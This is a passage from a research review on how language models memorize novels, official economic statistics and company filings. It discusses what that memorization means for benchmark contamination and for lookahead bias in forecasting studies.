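Commercial developers can also stop a model from reciting text that it still remembers. In its lawsuit against OpenAI, the *New York Times* showed GPT-4 repeating its articles nearly word for word. Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models*, tried prompts from the lawsuit and found that by May 2024 GPT-4 no longer repeated the articles. They attribute the change to further training or to filters on the model's output. If a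 commercial model refuses to recite a chapter or only paraphrases it, a tester therefore learns little about what the model remembers.

### Reciting a passage, recognizing a book and knowing its plot

Reciting text is only one way a model can show what it has learned about a book. It may also recognize a passage that it can't continue, or describe the story without having been trained on the text.

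Ravichander and colleagues compared two tests of whether a model knows a book, filling in missing words and continuing a passage. They took passages from popular older books, which they assumed the models knew, and from books published in 2023, after the models' cutoffs. In the first test, they blanked out words that were hard to guess from the context, such as characters' names, and classed a passage as known if the model filled in at least two correctly. When the missing words were names, 82% of the passages classed as known to GPT-4 came from the popular books. When they instead asked GPT-4 to continue a passage and measured the overlap with the original, the figure was 57%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. GPT-4 could often supply a missing name even though its continuations gave little sign that it knew the book.

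A model can recognize a book even after its text has been changed. Karpinska, Thai and colleagues (2024), in *One Thousand and One Pairs*, gave GPT-4 Turbo excerpts from novels whose main names had been replaced for another test. The model identified the original novels and pointed out which names had changed.

A model can also recite part of a book that was never in its training data. The seven largest models in the study by Cooper and colleagues had all memorized the same two passages of *Beloved*. Both contain famous quotations that many websites repeat, so a model could have learned them without being trained on the novel. Reciting a well-known line is therefore weak evidence that a model was trained on the chapter around it.

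Knowledge of the plot is harder to trace, since a model can learn it from study guides and summaries that share no wording with the book. Karpinska and colleagues object to tests based on freely available novels for this reason, but they don't measure how much such summaries help.

Verbatim memory can directly inflate scores on fill-in-the-blank tests such as the Children's Book Test. A model that can't recite a line of a novel may still do well on questions about its characters and events if it knows the plot, so a low coverage figure doesn't guarantee that the novel is safe for testing reading comprehension.

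### Why NoCha uses recent novels

A closed-book test seems like a simple check for all of this. If the model does no better than chance without the text, the tester concludes that the novel is safe to use. NovelQA, which introduces a set of questions about long novels, reports such a test.

Karpinska and colleagues argue that a model that fails a closed-book test on a novel may still have an advantage when the tester supplies the text. The model may have seen the novel in training but remember too little of it to answer questions unaided. The text may then help it recall more and answer the questions.

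The results for *Beloved* make it plausible that a model taking a reading test could draw on its memory of the book, though the researchers did not test this. Most of the novel looked unmemorized until they used longer prompts, and in a reading test the prompt is the whole book. This evidence is indirect, because predicting a novel's next sentence is not the same as answering a question about it. *Speak, Memory* provides more direct evidence. In it, Chang and colleagues found that models did much better on other tasks when the passages came from books the models had memorized.

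Karpinska and colleagues recommend testing on newly written text. Their test, NoCha, covers 67 books, of which 63 came out in 2023 or 2024. They recruited 23 people who had already read these books to write 1,001 pairs of claims. One claim in each pair is true, and the other is nearly the same but contains a false detail. The model gets the entire book and judges one claim at a time. It gets credit for a pair only if it judges both claims correctly, so guessing would score 25%. The best model in the original study, GPT-4o, scored 55.8%. Other readers of six of the books checked a sample of the claims and agreed with 97% of the labels.

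The team bought the recent novels and spent $3,330 on writing and checking the claims, plus about $8,000 on running the commercial models. Two of the researchers each put in about 160 hours of reviewing. The team also gave up the main practical advantage of old books, since a newly published novel is almost always in copyright. Because of copyright, and to keep developers from training on the test, the team has not released it in full, so other researchers can't rerun it on a new model.

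The NoCha questions that anyone can use cover four out-of-copyright classics: *Little Women*, *Anne of Green Gables*, *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes* and *The Great Gatsby*. These questions are also the most exposed to memorization. The NoCha paper says the four books were most likely in the models' training data, and *The Great Gatsby* is among the most thoroughly memorized books that Cooper and colleagues tested.

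The protection is also temporary. A novel from 2024 was new to the models in the original study but came out well before the training cutoffs of current models such as GPT-6 Astra. The NoCha team has promised to keep adding books, which means paying much of the cost again.

Models already have some relevant knowledge even when a novel is brand new. The six commercial models averaged 56.4% on historical fiction, 46.8% on contemporary fiction and 38.8% on speculative fiction. Karpinska and colleagues suggest that models may rely on general knowledge when a story takes place in the real world, but add that claims about some kinds of book may be harder. Other tests, such as SagaScale and XL2Bench, use well-known novels with screened questions or altered text.

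### Little-read books

An obscure public-domain book may work well as a held-out test, because anyone can publish it with the test and a model's training data is less likely to contain many copies of it. Cooper and colleagues provide some evidence for this. Among the 100 books they picked at random, Llama 3.1 70B had coverage above 10% for only two, *The Alchemist* and *Slaughterhouse-Five*, both very popular. Coverage was below 1% for about two thirds of the random books, and some of that coverage came from copyright notices. A little-read book also has fewer summaries and study guides from which a model could learn its plot.

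However, these results don't directly show how well models recall little-read public-domain books, such as a forgotten novel from the 1870s. All 100 randomly chosen books are still in copyright, and the researchers picked the seven public-domain titles themselves, all of them famous.

Such a novel probably has few copies and quotations on the web, which should make it harder for a model to recall. But it may also be in several of the downloadable collections of old books, which developers sometimes repeat in training, and that could make it easier to recall.

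Low coverage also can't show that a book was absent from a model's training data, and Cooper and colleagues warn against treating a failed extraction as evidence of absence. *Sandman Slim* and *Toscanini* were both in Llama's training data, yet Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce almost nothing from either.

A tester needs to know whether training on a book raises a model's score on questions about it, even when the model can't recite the text. Neither the extraction studies nor NoCha measures this. Researchers could measure it by training two otherwise identical models, one with the book and one without, and giving both the same reading test. Researchers have run this kind of experiment on translation, but it requires training models from scratch, which testers of commercial models can't do.

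## How well models remember official statistics

Language models remember some official statistics very well. GPT-4o's figures for monthly US unemployment since 1990 were off by 0.03 percentage points on average, while another model released the same year missed most of the quarterly swings in economic growth. Unlike the text of a novel, official figures change after publication as agencies revise them, so a question about one quarter can have several right answers, and a model may give a mixture of them.

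### Recall by series

In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) tested how well Claude 3.5 Sonnet remembered four US series. They used the June 2024 version, which has a knowledge cutoff of April 2024, and gave it no web access.

The series were the unemployment rate, four-quarter consumer price inflation, and the annualized quarterly growth of real GDP and of industrial production. The researchers asked for each quarter's value ten times and averaged the answers, because they varied between repetitions. For GDP growth, the standard deviation of the answers for a single quarter was about 0.8 percentage points.

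The table gives the root mean squared error, a typical size of miss that counts large misses more heavily, in percentage points.

| Decade | Unemployment | Inflation | GDP growth | Industrial production growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 0.36 | 1.46 | 3.68 | 13.45 |
| 1970s | 0.27 | 1.19 | 3.54 | 7.59 |
| 1990s | 0.08 | 0.23 | 1.12 | 3.74 |
| 2010s | 0.07 | 0.15 | 1.07 | 2.60 |

The model recalled recent unemployment and inflation closely. Its GDP figures followed booms and recessions but missed many quarter-to-quarter swings, and its industrial production figures missed nearly all of them.

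Part of this gap comes from the series themselves. Unemployment moves slowly, so a model that remembers only the approximate rate for that year will be nearly right. Expressing a quarter's growth as an annual rate also multiplies both the growth and any error in it by about four. The larger errors for early decades are hard to interpret. There may be less text about the 1950s, but the economy was also more volatile then.

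The model's errors for most of the series roughly doubled over the year before its cutoff. Crane and colleagues suggest that journalists had already reported that year's figures, but no one had yet written books or academic papers about them. A model may therefore have seen a statistic from just before its cutoff less often than one from five years earlier.

### Why one quarter has several right answers

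A statistical agency publishes its first estimate before it has all the data. It revises the estimate as more data arrive and when it updates its seasonal adjustment or changes its methods. The first published value is called the first release, and a vintage is the whole series as it stood on a given date.

*Forecasting in the Fog* (Agyekum and Obese, 2026) gives the first quarter of 2022 as an example. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis first reported that real GDP had fallen at an annual rate of 1.4%. It revised this to 1.5% a month later, and to 1.6% in its third estimate. Each figure was for a time the official answer to how fast the US economy shrank that quarter, and later revisions can add more. A model could also answer "0.4%", which is roughly the quarterly equivalent of a 1.6% annual rate. A fair question therefore has to name both the measure and the release.

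This quarter was typical. Agyekum and Obese counted revisions from 2000 to 2026 in ALFRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's archive of past versions of economic data.

| Series | Average revisions per figure | Most revisions | Share of figures ever revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 1.9 | 5 | 58.2% |
| Consumer price index | 5.0 | 7 | 97.2% |
| Real GDP | 10.3 | 15 | 99.1% |
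| Personal consumption price index | 10.7 | 18 | 99.7% |
| Nonfarm payrolls (jobs outside farming) | 12.9 | 22 | 99.7% |

These counts measure how often a figure changes, not by how much. Revisions to the consumer price index are usually tiny. Some GDP revisions only restate output in the prices of a new base year, which changes the dollar amount but hardly affects the growth rate. Still, a model's training data will contain far fewer versions of an unemployment rate than of a GDP figure, which may be one reason the model remembers unemployment better.

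### How models mix vintages

Crane and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet separately for the first release of GDP growth and for the fully revised value. For the 2010s, its typical error was 0.55 points on first releases and 1.07 points on revised values. News coverage probably explains the difference, since journalists report the first release widely and pay little attention to revisions.

The researchers then looked for the weighted average of the two published values that best matched the model's answers for 1980 to 2019:

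model's answer ≈ w × first release + (1 − w) × revised value.

If the model had fully distinguished first releases from revised values, w would be 1 when it was asked for the first release and 0 when it was asked for the revised value. The estimates were 0.66 and 0.41. With these weights, if an agency first reported growth of 2.0% and later revised it to 3.0%, the model would give about 2.3% as the first release and 2.6% as the revised value.

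The formula is only approximate and missed the model's actual answers by about 1.4 points. Each quarter's result is also an average of ten answers, so some of the blending could come from the model giving the first release on some attempts and the revised value on others. Either way, the likely cause is that training texts often don't make clear which vintage a figure comes from.

Blending makes closed-book scores hard to interpret. A tester who checks answers only against today's figures will mark a correctly remembered first release as wrong and underestimate the model's exposure. Accepting any figure within a point of the truth avoids this, but it also gives credit for guesses. It is better to score each answer against both the first release and the current value and report the two results separately.

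Blending also undermines historical simulation, in which a researcher asks a model to act as a forecaster at some past date. In early May 2022, a real forecaster knew only the -1.4% figure. A model that remembers -1.6% is using a number that didn't exist yet. Supplying the figures as they stood at the time helps, and *HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) builds a test from ALFRED vintages for this reason. But the later figures remain in the model's parameters.

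Data from later quarters may also affect what a model remembers about a given quarter. Crane and colleagues asked for first releases again, this time telling the model not to use data from after the quarter in question. They checked whether its errors were related to surprises in the next quarter, measured as actual growth minus the median prediction in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. If the model followed the instruction, its errors should be unrelated to these surprises.

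A simple comparison found no link between the model's estimate of growth in one quarter and actual growth in the next. A link appeared once the researchers controlled for recent growth and the growth forecasters expected. Between 1990 and 2024, excluding 2020, the model's estimate for a quarter was 0.16 points higher for each point by which growth in the next quarter beat expectations. The same analysis of the whole period since 1960 found no clear effect, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary.

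### Release dates

To imitate a forecaster from the past, a model must also identify which figures had been published by then. Crane and colleagues tested this with 13 monthly indicators over 60 weeks from January 2014. For every day in that period, they asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet ten times for the latest month each agency had reported by 5 pm. They flagged a series on any day when more than half of the answers named a month not yet reported.

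The model did well on each individual series. Its worst was consumer prices, flagged as wrong on just under 7% of days. But the errors fell on different days for different series, so at least one series was wrong on 20.2% of days. Most of these errors came shortly before a release. For example, the Bureau of Labor Statistics published the December 2014 jobs report unusually late, on 9 January 2015, and the model's answers placed it about a week earlier.

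The model cited old data after a new release more often than it cited data that had not yet been published. Crane and colleagues tried to correct this by telling the model to name a new release whenever it was at least 51% sure. This improved accuracy for construction spending but reduced it for consumer prices, where the model cited unpublished data more often than before.

### GPT-4o's recall

Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested GPT-4o, which has a knowledge cutoff of October 2023. They gave it a series name and a date and asked for the value. For US data from January 1990 to September 2023, its average error was 0.03 points for unemployment, 0.04 for inflation and 0.15 for GDP growth. Llama 3.1 70B did less well, with an error of 0.48 points for GDP growth. Results were similar for inflation and unemployment in the euro area, Britain, Japan and China.

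GPT-4o appears to recall GDP much better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet does. Crane and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the model or the wording of the prompt. The two studies also summarize errors differently. One reports the average error, and the other reports the root mean squared error, which is never smaller than the average error for the same answers.

Models don't always blend figures from different releases, either. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the earliest estimate of the monthly change in payrolls, the most heavily revised series in Agyekum and Obese's count. Its average error was 66% of the true figure over the whole period, but rounded to 0.00% for the 108 months from October 2014. The monthly jobs number gets heavy news coverage on the day it comes out, which may be why the model remembered the first estimates.

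### Telling a model to ignore later events

Researchers often try to prevent lookahead bias by telling a model to use only information from before a certain date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues tested this by imposing a false cutoff of December 2010 on GPT-4o and asking it for quarterly GDP growth. They placed the cutoff in the system message (standing instructions that come before the user's question), in the question, or in both. The table shows how often the model put growth on the correct side of 2.5%.

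| Where the 2010 cutoff appeared | Correct, 1990–2010 | Correct, 2011–2023 | Quarters answered after 2010 | Quarters refused after 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System message only | 97.6% | 98.0% | 50 | 1 |
| Question only | 98.8% | 66.7% | 18 | 32 |
| Both | 97.6% | 69.2% | 13 | 38 |

The paper emphasizes the first row, where accuracy was the same on both sides of the false cutoff. However, the prompt for that row included no instruction to ignore anything. The system message gave December 2010 as the knowledge cutoff and October 2023 as the current date, and the question was only a request for the figure. In the other two conditions, the question included a request to "restrict your knowledge pool to the end of 2010". GPT-4o then refused to answer for most of the later quarters and was right on about two thirds of those it answered. The first row therefore shows that stating a false cutoff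 doesn't block recall, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of explicit instructions.

Other tests give better evidence that models fail to ignore later information when told to. Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked GPT-4o for the level of the S&P 500 and told it to use nothing from after the previous day. Its average error was 0.81%, compared with 0.61% without the instruction and about 17% for dates after its real training cutoff. Crane and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to forecast as if it were the middle of a past quarter. Its errors were only modestly larger than when it could use everything it remembered, and often smaller than those of professional forecasters. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) examines the same problem in macroeconomic forecasting.

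### The non-identification argument

Lopez-Lira and colleagues also argue that such experiments can't measure how well a model would have forecast without its memory. In their notation, the tester wants δ(θₜ, Qₜ), the answer from a model trained only on text up to date t, but gets δ(θ, Qₜ, P), the answer from the fully trained model with an added instruction P, such as "use only data before 2010". The instruction changes the prompt but not the parameters θ.

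If the model's answer is right, it may have followed the instruction and forecast well, or it may have recalled the outcome. If the answer is wrong, the model may have followed the instruction and forecast badly, or it may still have drawn on later text, for example by imitating what forecasters of the time are known to have believed. Every answer fits both explanations, so no number of answers can settle what the model trained up to t would have said. Economists call such a quantity non-identified. The same problem affects a model fine-tuned to forget later events, because an outside observer can't tell whether it has forgotten them or learned to withhold them.

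The argument holds only if the tester makes no further assumptions, but sometimes a further assumption is reasonable. In the first row of the table, GPT-4o's average error for 2011 to 2023, a period that includes the pandemic, was 0.05 points. The official estimate for the first quarter of 2022 changed by twice that much in a month. No forecaster could plausibly be so accurate, so the model must have been recalling most of these figures. The argument matters more when accuracy is good but not implausibly high, because either skill or partial memory could then explain it.

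### How much the 40% figure can show

Lopez-Lira and colleagues contrast the 98.0% with accuracy of only 40% after GPT-4o's real cutoff. The 40% comes from very few quarters. The paper lists six, but 40% of six is not a whole number, so the model presumably got two out of five right. The researchers also used a different prompt for this period, with a system message telling the model that its training data ran to the end of 2025.

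Five answers are still enough to show that accuracy fell, but not by how much. If accuracy had stayed at 98%, the chance of two or fewer correct answers would be less than 1 in 10,000. A 95% confidence interval for two out of five runs from about 5% to 85%, which includes the accuracy of both a guesser and a skilled forecaster.

The choice of measure matters too. An estimate of 2.4% counts as wrong if growth was 2.6%, even though it is close. When Lopez-Lira and colleagues scored whether growth had risen or fallen since the previous quarter, GPT-4o was right for every quarter after its cutoff and 97% of those before it. Using models that could not have known the outcomes, Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026) found in *Reading or Remembering?* that 50% is not always the right baseline for guessing.

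Monthly series give firmer evidence that recall stopped at the cutoff. GPT-4o put unemployment on the correct side of 4% in 99% of months before the cutoff and 53% of the 17 months after. Lopez-Lira and colleagues themselves warn against using a small post-cutoff sample to rule out memorization, but recommend making post-cutoff data the main test when there is enough of it. Live tests such as *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* add to that data.

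### What models know and what they claim to know

Two studies from 2026 test newer models. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested whether a model's own claims about its knowledge are reliable. If they were, a tester could drop every question the model claimed to know. The test, FinDendro, has 2,226 US facts from 1999 to 2026. It covers twelve monthly economic series, share prices and Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions, but not GDP. The researchers scored answers against the value published at the time. October 2025 has no unemployment or inflation figure because of the federal government shutdown.

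Each numerical question has four answer options, spaced about one typical monthly change apart. A model could have answered 47% of the numerical questions correctly by repeating the previous month's value, so the researchers excluded those questions from the accuracy score. Guessing would score about 27% on the remaining 1,340 facts. In a separate prompt, the researchers paired each value with either "I know this value" or "I do not know this value", and the model had to choose one pair.

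| Model | Correct | Claimed to know | Correct on facts it claimed not to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 30% |

The first two columns are not strictly comparable, because the claims cover all 2,226 facts. Both columns also include facts from after the models' training, where "I do not know" is the right response. But even within the period that GPT-5 demonstrably knew about, it claimed not to know 46% of the facts, yet it got 75% of those right in the plain test. Dropping the questions it claimed to know would therefore leave a heavily contaminated test. Smaller models tended instead to claim knowledge they didn't have.

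GPT-4o's 50% is low compared with its results in the earlier study. FinDendro is harder because it excludes months when a figure barely moved, and because it includes share prices and almost three years of data from after GPT-4o's cutoff.

Qian and colleagues also tested date instructions by asking models to predict each value, first with no date and then with a line such as "Assume that today is May 31, 2023". The date cut the share of outcomes that GPT-5 reported as known from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. This is stronger evidence than the GPT-4o experiment because the model had to choose an option, so refusals couldn't distort the comparison.

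The study also estimated each model's effective knowledge cutoff, defined as the point when accuracy fell halfway from its 2015–2020 level to chance. For GPT-5 this was the third quarter of 2024, which matches its stated cutoff. For Llama 3.3 70B it was the second quarter of 2021, two and a half years before the stated date. Jia likewise found effective cutoffs up to eight months before the stated ones. Statistics from between the two cutoffs may still be unsuitable as held-out tests, because a model with low average accuracy may remember particular figures.

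### Approximate memories

In *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts*, Bhaskara, Gupta and Yeon (2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 1,300 questions from the prediction market Polymarket that had closed in 2023 or 2024. The questions concern events rather than statistical series, but the models' errors resemble those in GDP recall. For example, one model recalls that Anna Sawai won an Emmy but dates the ceremony a week late.

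Each model had to state whether it remembered the event and, if so, give the outcome and supporting facts. A wrong outcome scored 0, a right outcome with factual errors 0.5, and a fully correct answer 1. The models averaged between 0.88 and 0.94 overall, and about 0.96 on economics. These averages appear to leave out questions about events a model didn't remember, which made up 21% to 33% of the total.

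The researchers then compared each forecast with the model's memory of the ten most similar past questions. Forecasts were worse when more of those memories were wrong. The researchers scored forecasts with the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The models' average score was about 0.10. When the share of wrong memories was ten percentage points higher, the score was about 0.02 higher. For missing memories, the same difference in share went with an increase about a third as large.

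The study found a correlation, and its main accuracy tests used the 2023 and 2024 questions, whose answers the models may have remembered. On questions that were still open, better memory of similar events was associated with forecasts closer to the market price on two of three measures. If the pattern also holds for statistics, a model that confidently misremembers a GDP figure may forecast worse than one that was never trained on it.

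## What models know of company filings

Language models recall the revenue of large companies much better than that of small ones. They also give more wrong figures for large companies, so a wrong answer doesn't show that the right one was absent from a model's training data. A filing published after a model's training ended can still contain material the model has learned, because companies repeat old wording and figures in each new report.

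### Recall of revenue figures

*Beyond the Reported Cutoff* (Shah, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gave models a closed-book test of 197,011 questions, each about a named company's revenue in a given financial year. The questions covered 17,621 companies on US stock exchanges from 1980 to 2022. The correct values came from Compustat, a commercial database of company accounts.

The researchers counted an answer as a success if it was less than 10% away from the true figure, and as a hallucination if it was further off. They counted answers without a number separately.

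Llama 3 70B succeeded for 54.17% of companies in 2017 but only 6.32% in 1995, when EDGAR began covering all US listed companies. The other models in the full test, Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, also did better on recent years. The trend also appeared among 430 companies with records for every year, so changes in which companies were listed don't explain it.

All four models did worse on 2021 and 2022 than on 2018 to 2020. Shah and colleagues do not explain this dip. It may have the same cause as the drop that Crane and colleagues found for official statistics from just before a model's cutoff.

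The 10% rule is lenient. If a company's revenue grows from $1 billion to $1.05 billion, a model that gives the previous year's figure is 4.8% off, which counts as a success. The 54.17% success rate therefore includes some approximate knowledge. Newer models may recall more, since the DeepSeek model in Ye's much smaller test usually came within 5%.

### How company size affects recall

Shah and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how success depends on a company's market value, which is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. If p is the probability of a success, their equation is

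ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α + β × log₁₀(market value) + an adjustment for the year.

The odds of a success are p ÷ (1 − p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. For Llama 3 70B, β is 1.0091. A tenfold increase in market value raises log₁₀(market value) by 1, which adds 1.0091 to the log-odds and so multiplies the odds by e^1.0091, or about 2.74.

Suppose the model has a 20% chance of correctly stating a small company's revenue. The odds are 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. For a company ten times larger in the same year, the odds are 0.25 × 2.74 = 0.685, a probability of 0.685 ÷ 1.685, or about 41%. If the smaller company's chance were 50%, the larger one's would be about 73%. The effect was similar in the other models, with β ranging from 0.92 for GPT-4o to 1.29 for GPT-4o mini.

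Models also did better on companies that attracted more investors, had more downloads of their filings from EDGAR or wrote more readable reports. The researchers tested each of these factors without controlling for company size, so some may matter only because large companies tend to score higher on them.

Hallucinations were also more common for larger companies. For Llama 3 70B, a tenfold increase in market value added 0.1914 to the log-odds of a wrong number, which multiplies the odds by about 1.21. The table applies both effects to a small company, assuming for illustration that the model is right 20% of the time and wrong 20% of the time.

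| Answer | Small company | Company ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10% of the true figure | 20% | 41% |
| Wrong number | 20% | 23% |
| No number | 60% | 36% |

Right and wrong answers can both increase because the model leaves fewer questions unanswered. In this example, the model gives more wrong numbers for the larger company, but they make up a smaller share of the numbers it gives, just over a third compared with half for the smaller company.

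Shah and colleagues suggest that models are more confident about large companies and recent years. One plausible reason is that a model's training data includes many figures for a large company, such as its revenue in other years or the sales of one division. The model can then produce a believable number even when it hasn't memorized the right one. For an obscure company, it may have no figures to draw on.

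A correct answer about a company's revenue doesn't prove that the model was trained on the filing, because revenue figures also appear elsewhere. Models know the revenue of large companies better than that of small ones, probably because there is more other text about large companies. Every listed company files an annual report, so if models learned revenue only from EDGAR, they should know small companies nearly as well as large ones. A figure that appears only in the 10-K would be better evidence that the model was trained on the filing.

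### Tests built on filings

Tests based on company filings usually supply the relevant text, so a model doesn't need to remember it. *FinanceBench* (Islam, Kannappan and colleagues, 2023) does this with a large set of questions about US companies. *SECQUE* (Ben Yoash, Brief and colleagues, 2025) has fewer questions, but they require more analysis. *Fin-RATE* adds questions that compare companies or follow one company over several years.

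| Test | Questions | Filings | How the team produced the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinanceBench | 10,231 | 361, from 2015 to 2023 | Mostly templates filled with figures that analysts had extracted |
| SECQUE | 565 | 45, from 2018 to 2024 | Three financial experts wrote them, and two more reviewed them |
| *Fin-RATE* | 7,500 | 2,472, from 2020 to 2025 | A language model wrote them, two models screened them and people checked them |

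The template questions in FinanceBench are the easiest to answer from memory. One is about Boeing's cost of goods sold in fiscal 2022, which was $63,078 million. Like the revenue questions, it specifies the company, the item and the year, so a model that has memorized the figure can answer without a document.

For SECQUE, the experts had to write questions that a reader could answer from the supplied text alone, but a model could still answer them from memory. For example, one question is how NVIDIA's interest coverage ratio (operating income divided by interest expense) changed from 2023 to 2024. It rose from 4,224 ÷ 262 = 16.1 to 32,972 ÷ 257 = 128.3. A model that had memorized those four numbers could answer without the supplied text.

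*Fin-RATE* also supplies the text, and its main paper doesn't report checking whether models had already seen the filings. On questions about a single passage, GPT-4.1 scored 38.6% with the right text and 37.6% when it could also search the web. The filings are online, so outside knowledge of them apparently added little once the model had the text. Human experts scored 92.4%, so the model had room to improve.

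Another test for memorization is how well a model answers without the right text. According to Fortune (2023), GPT-4-Turbo correctly answered 79% of a 150-question sample from FinanceBench when its prompt contained the whole filing. Islam and colleagues report that it answered 81% of the questions incorrectly or not at all when it had to rely on passages that a search system picked from all the filings. If the model had memorized most of the answers, poor search results would have lowered its accuracy less.

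*Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) draws the same conclusion from a test on annual reports, in which newer models consistently failed when the correct passage was missing. This is good evidence that memory didn't produce most of the scores, but weaker evidence that the models had memorized none of the answers. A model given the wrong passage may follow it or decline to answer, even if it has memorized the right figure.

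The same paper reports average accuracy of 76.8%, 77.4% and 81.0% on reports from 2021, 2022 and 2023, and treats the lack of a decline as further evidence against contamination. But the models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was released in 2025, so its training data could have included reports from all three years. A comparison by year is useful only if some of the reports were published after the model's training cutoff. *EDINET-Bench* (2025), a test on Japanese annual reports, also found no decline for recent years. The models it tested could rarely identify a company from its figures, with accuracy of 5% or less, but the paper concludes that only reports from after the cutoff would rule out contamination.

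*FinVerBench* (2026) similarly concludes that a model tested on finding altered numbers in financial statements could spot a change by remembering the true number, without checking whether the accounts add up.

A public test can also end up in a model's training data. Islam and colleagues put the 150 FinanceBench questions online in 2023 with their answers and evidence. *Bad Genius* (2026) uses the same questions to test agents that run on GPT-5.4, a model recent enough to have been trained on them. A high closed-book score today could therefore reflect memory of the filings, the test, or both.

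### Why a new filing is only partly new

Some test builders choose recent filings to avoid these problems, although new filings also contain old material. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025), for example, concentrates on documents from 2024 onwards, after most models' cutoffs at the time.

Companies print earlier figures next to current ones so that readers can compare them. In *Show Your Work*, Nandula (2026) tested small open models on 90 filings, 89 of them from 2026. One question asked for Bank of America's net change in derivatives in the first nine months of 2025. The line for this item in the bank's quarterly report has four figures: (1,496), 636, (2,874) and 3,145. The right answer is 3,145, but Qwen3.5-9B gave −2,874, from another column. The bank would have published the 2025 figure a year earlier, so a model could have been trained on it before the 2026 report existed.

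Across ten models in this test, accuracy on the main financial statements averaged about 67% for prior-period figures and 79% for current ones. If memory had helped, the earlier figures should have been easier to extract. But several of these models came out in 2024 or 2025, too early to have learned many of the prior-period figures, so the comparison is weak evidence about models with later cutoffs.

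Nandula also required models to cite the page and quote the passage containing the figure. A model therefore earned no credit for a remembered figure alone, though memory could still help it choose among several figures on the right line.

Companies also face many of the same risks each year and describe them in much the same way. As a result, search systems in *Fin-RATE* sometimes ranked similar paragraphs from other years above the passage from the right year.

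*The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models* reports that a filter for near-duplicate passages removed about 1.9% of the tokens from its corpus of 10-Ks, quarterly 10-Qs and proxy statements (documents that companies send to shareholders before a vote). That seems low for a corpus with ten years of filings from each company, and the method partly explains why.

The filter used MinHash, a quick way to estimate the Jaccard similarity of two passages. Jaccard similarity is the number of short word sequences the passages share, divided by the number of distinct sequences across the two. Suppose a company describes a risk in 100 such sequences, then keeps 70 the next year and replaces 30. The two versions contain 130 distinct sequences, so their similarity is 70 ÷ 130, or about 54%. A filter that removes only very similar passages would keep both, even though the company reused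 70% of its text.

The filter was also never applied to most of the repeated numbers, because the corpus kept only long narrative sections, such as risk factors and notes to the accounts, and discarded content that software couldn't reliably turn into prose, including many tables. It left out 9.6% of the downloaded filings because too little text remained. The 1.9% is therefore best read as a minimum for close copies of prose, not as an estimate of how much of a new filing repeats old material.

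The training results also suggest that filings are repetitive. Two small Llama models made most of their progress at predicting filing text within the first 200 million tokens and improved little after about 250 million. A model trained on older filings may therefore be able to predict much of a new one without having seen it.

Even a recent filing can repeat older material, such as prior-period figures in its comparison columns and standard risk descriptions. Questions about current-period figures and newly reported events are therefore safer for testing extraction.

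### Memory in forecasts from company news

Researchers also use models to predict share prices or investment from company news. These tasks are future-variant, so they are open to lookahead bias.

Models can recall some of these outcomes. *Profit Mirage* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok-3 on events from January 2022 to June 2023. Average accuracy ranged from 85% for share prices to 93% for the market's reaction to company announcements. *MacroLens* (2026) found far less recall of closing prices from a later period ending in June 2025. Gemini 3 Flash came within 5% of the true price on only 8.5% of 200 questions, and GPT-5.1 declined to answer any of them.

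Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, developed a test of whether such memories affect a particular set of forecasts. They first measure what the model remembers. They give Llama 3.3 70B only a company's name, its stock symbol and a date, and ask whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model can answer "up", "down" or "unknown". The researchers read off the probability of each answer and calculate the lookahead propensity, or LAP:

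LAP = P(up) + P(down).

A value near 1 means the model picks a direction, and a value near 0 means it answers "unknown". The prompt contains no news, so the researchers attribute any choice of direction to training. For example, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan on 28 July 2020, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. When asked only about Kodak on 29 July, the model gave "up" a probability of about 99.99%.

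The model then reads a real headline and rates it as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price. The researchers fit this regression:

next-day return = φ × rating + η × LAP + δ × (rating × LAP) + adjustments for the company and date.

A rating one step higher goes with a return that is higher by φ + δ × LAP. If the model bases its rating only on the headline, its memory of the date shouldn't matter and δ should be zero. A positive δ means the ratings predict returns better when the model remembers the outcome, which the researchers take as a sign of lookahead bias.

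The test covered 91,357 headlines about 1,587 companies from 2012 to 2023. The estimates were 0.141 percentage points for φ and 0.162 for δ, so a rating one step higher went with a return 0.14 points higher when LAP was 0 and 0.30 points higher when LAP was 1. The t-statistic for δ was 3.64, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

The model's answers to the recall question also predicted returns without a headline, but only in the half of the sample with higher LAP. This shows that the model's recall was partly accurate, not just confident guessing.

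Gao and colleagues ran the same test on nearly 107,000 earnings calls. The model used each call to predict the company's capital expenditure two quarters later. Its answers rarely indicated recall of this outcome, with LAP above 0.5 in only 2.1% of cases. The estimate of δ was again positive but less certain, with a t-statistic of 2.01. A one-standard-deviation increase in LAP strengthened the forecast's effect by about 12%, compared with 32% for headlines.

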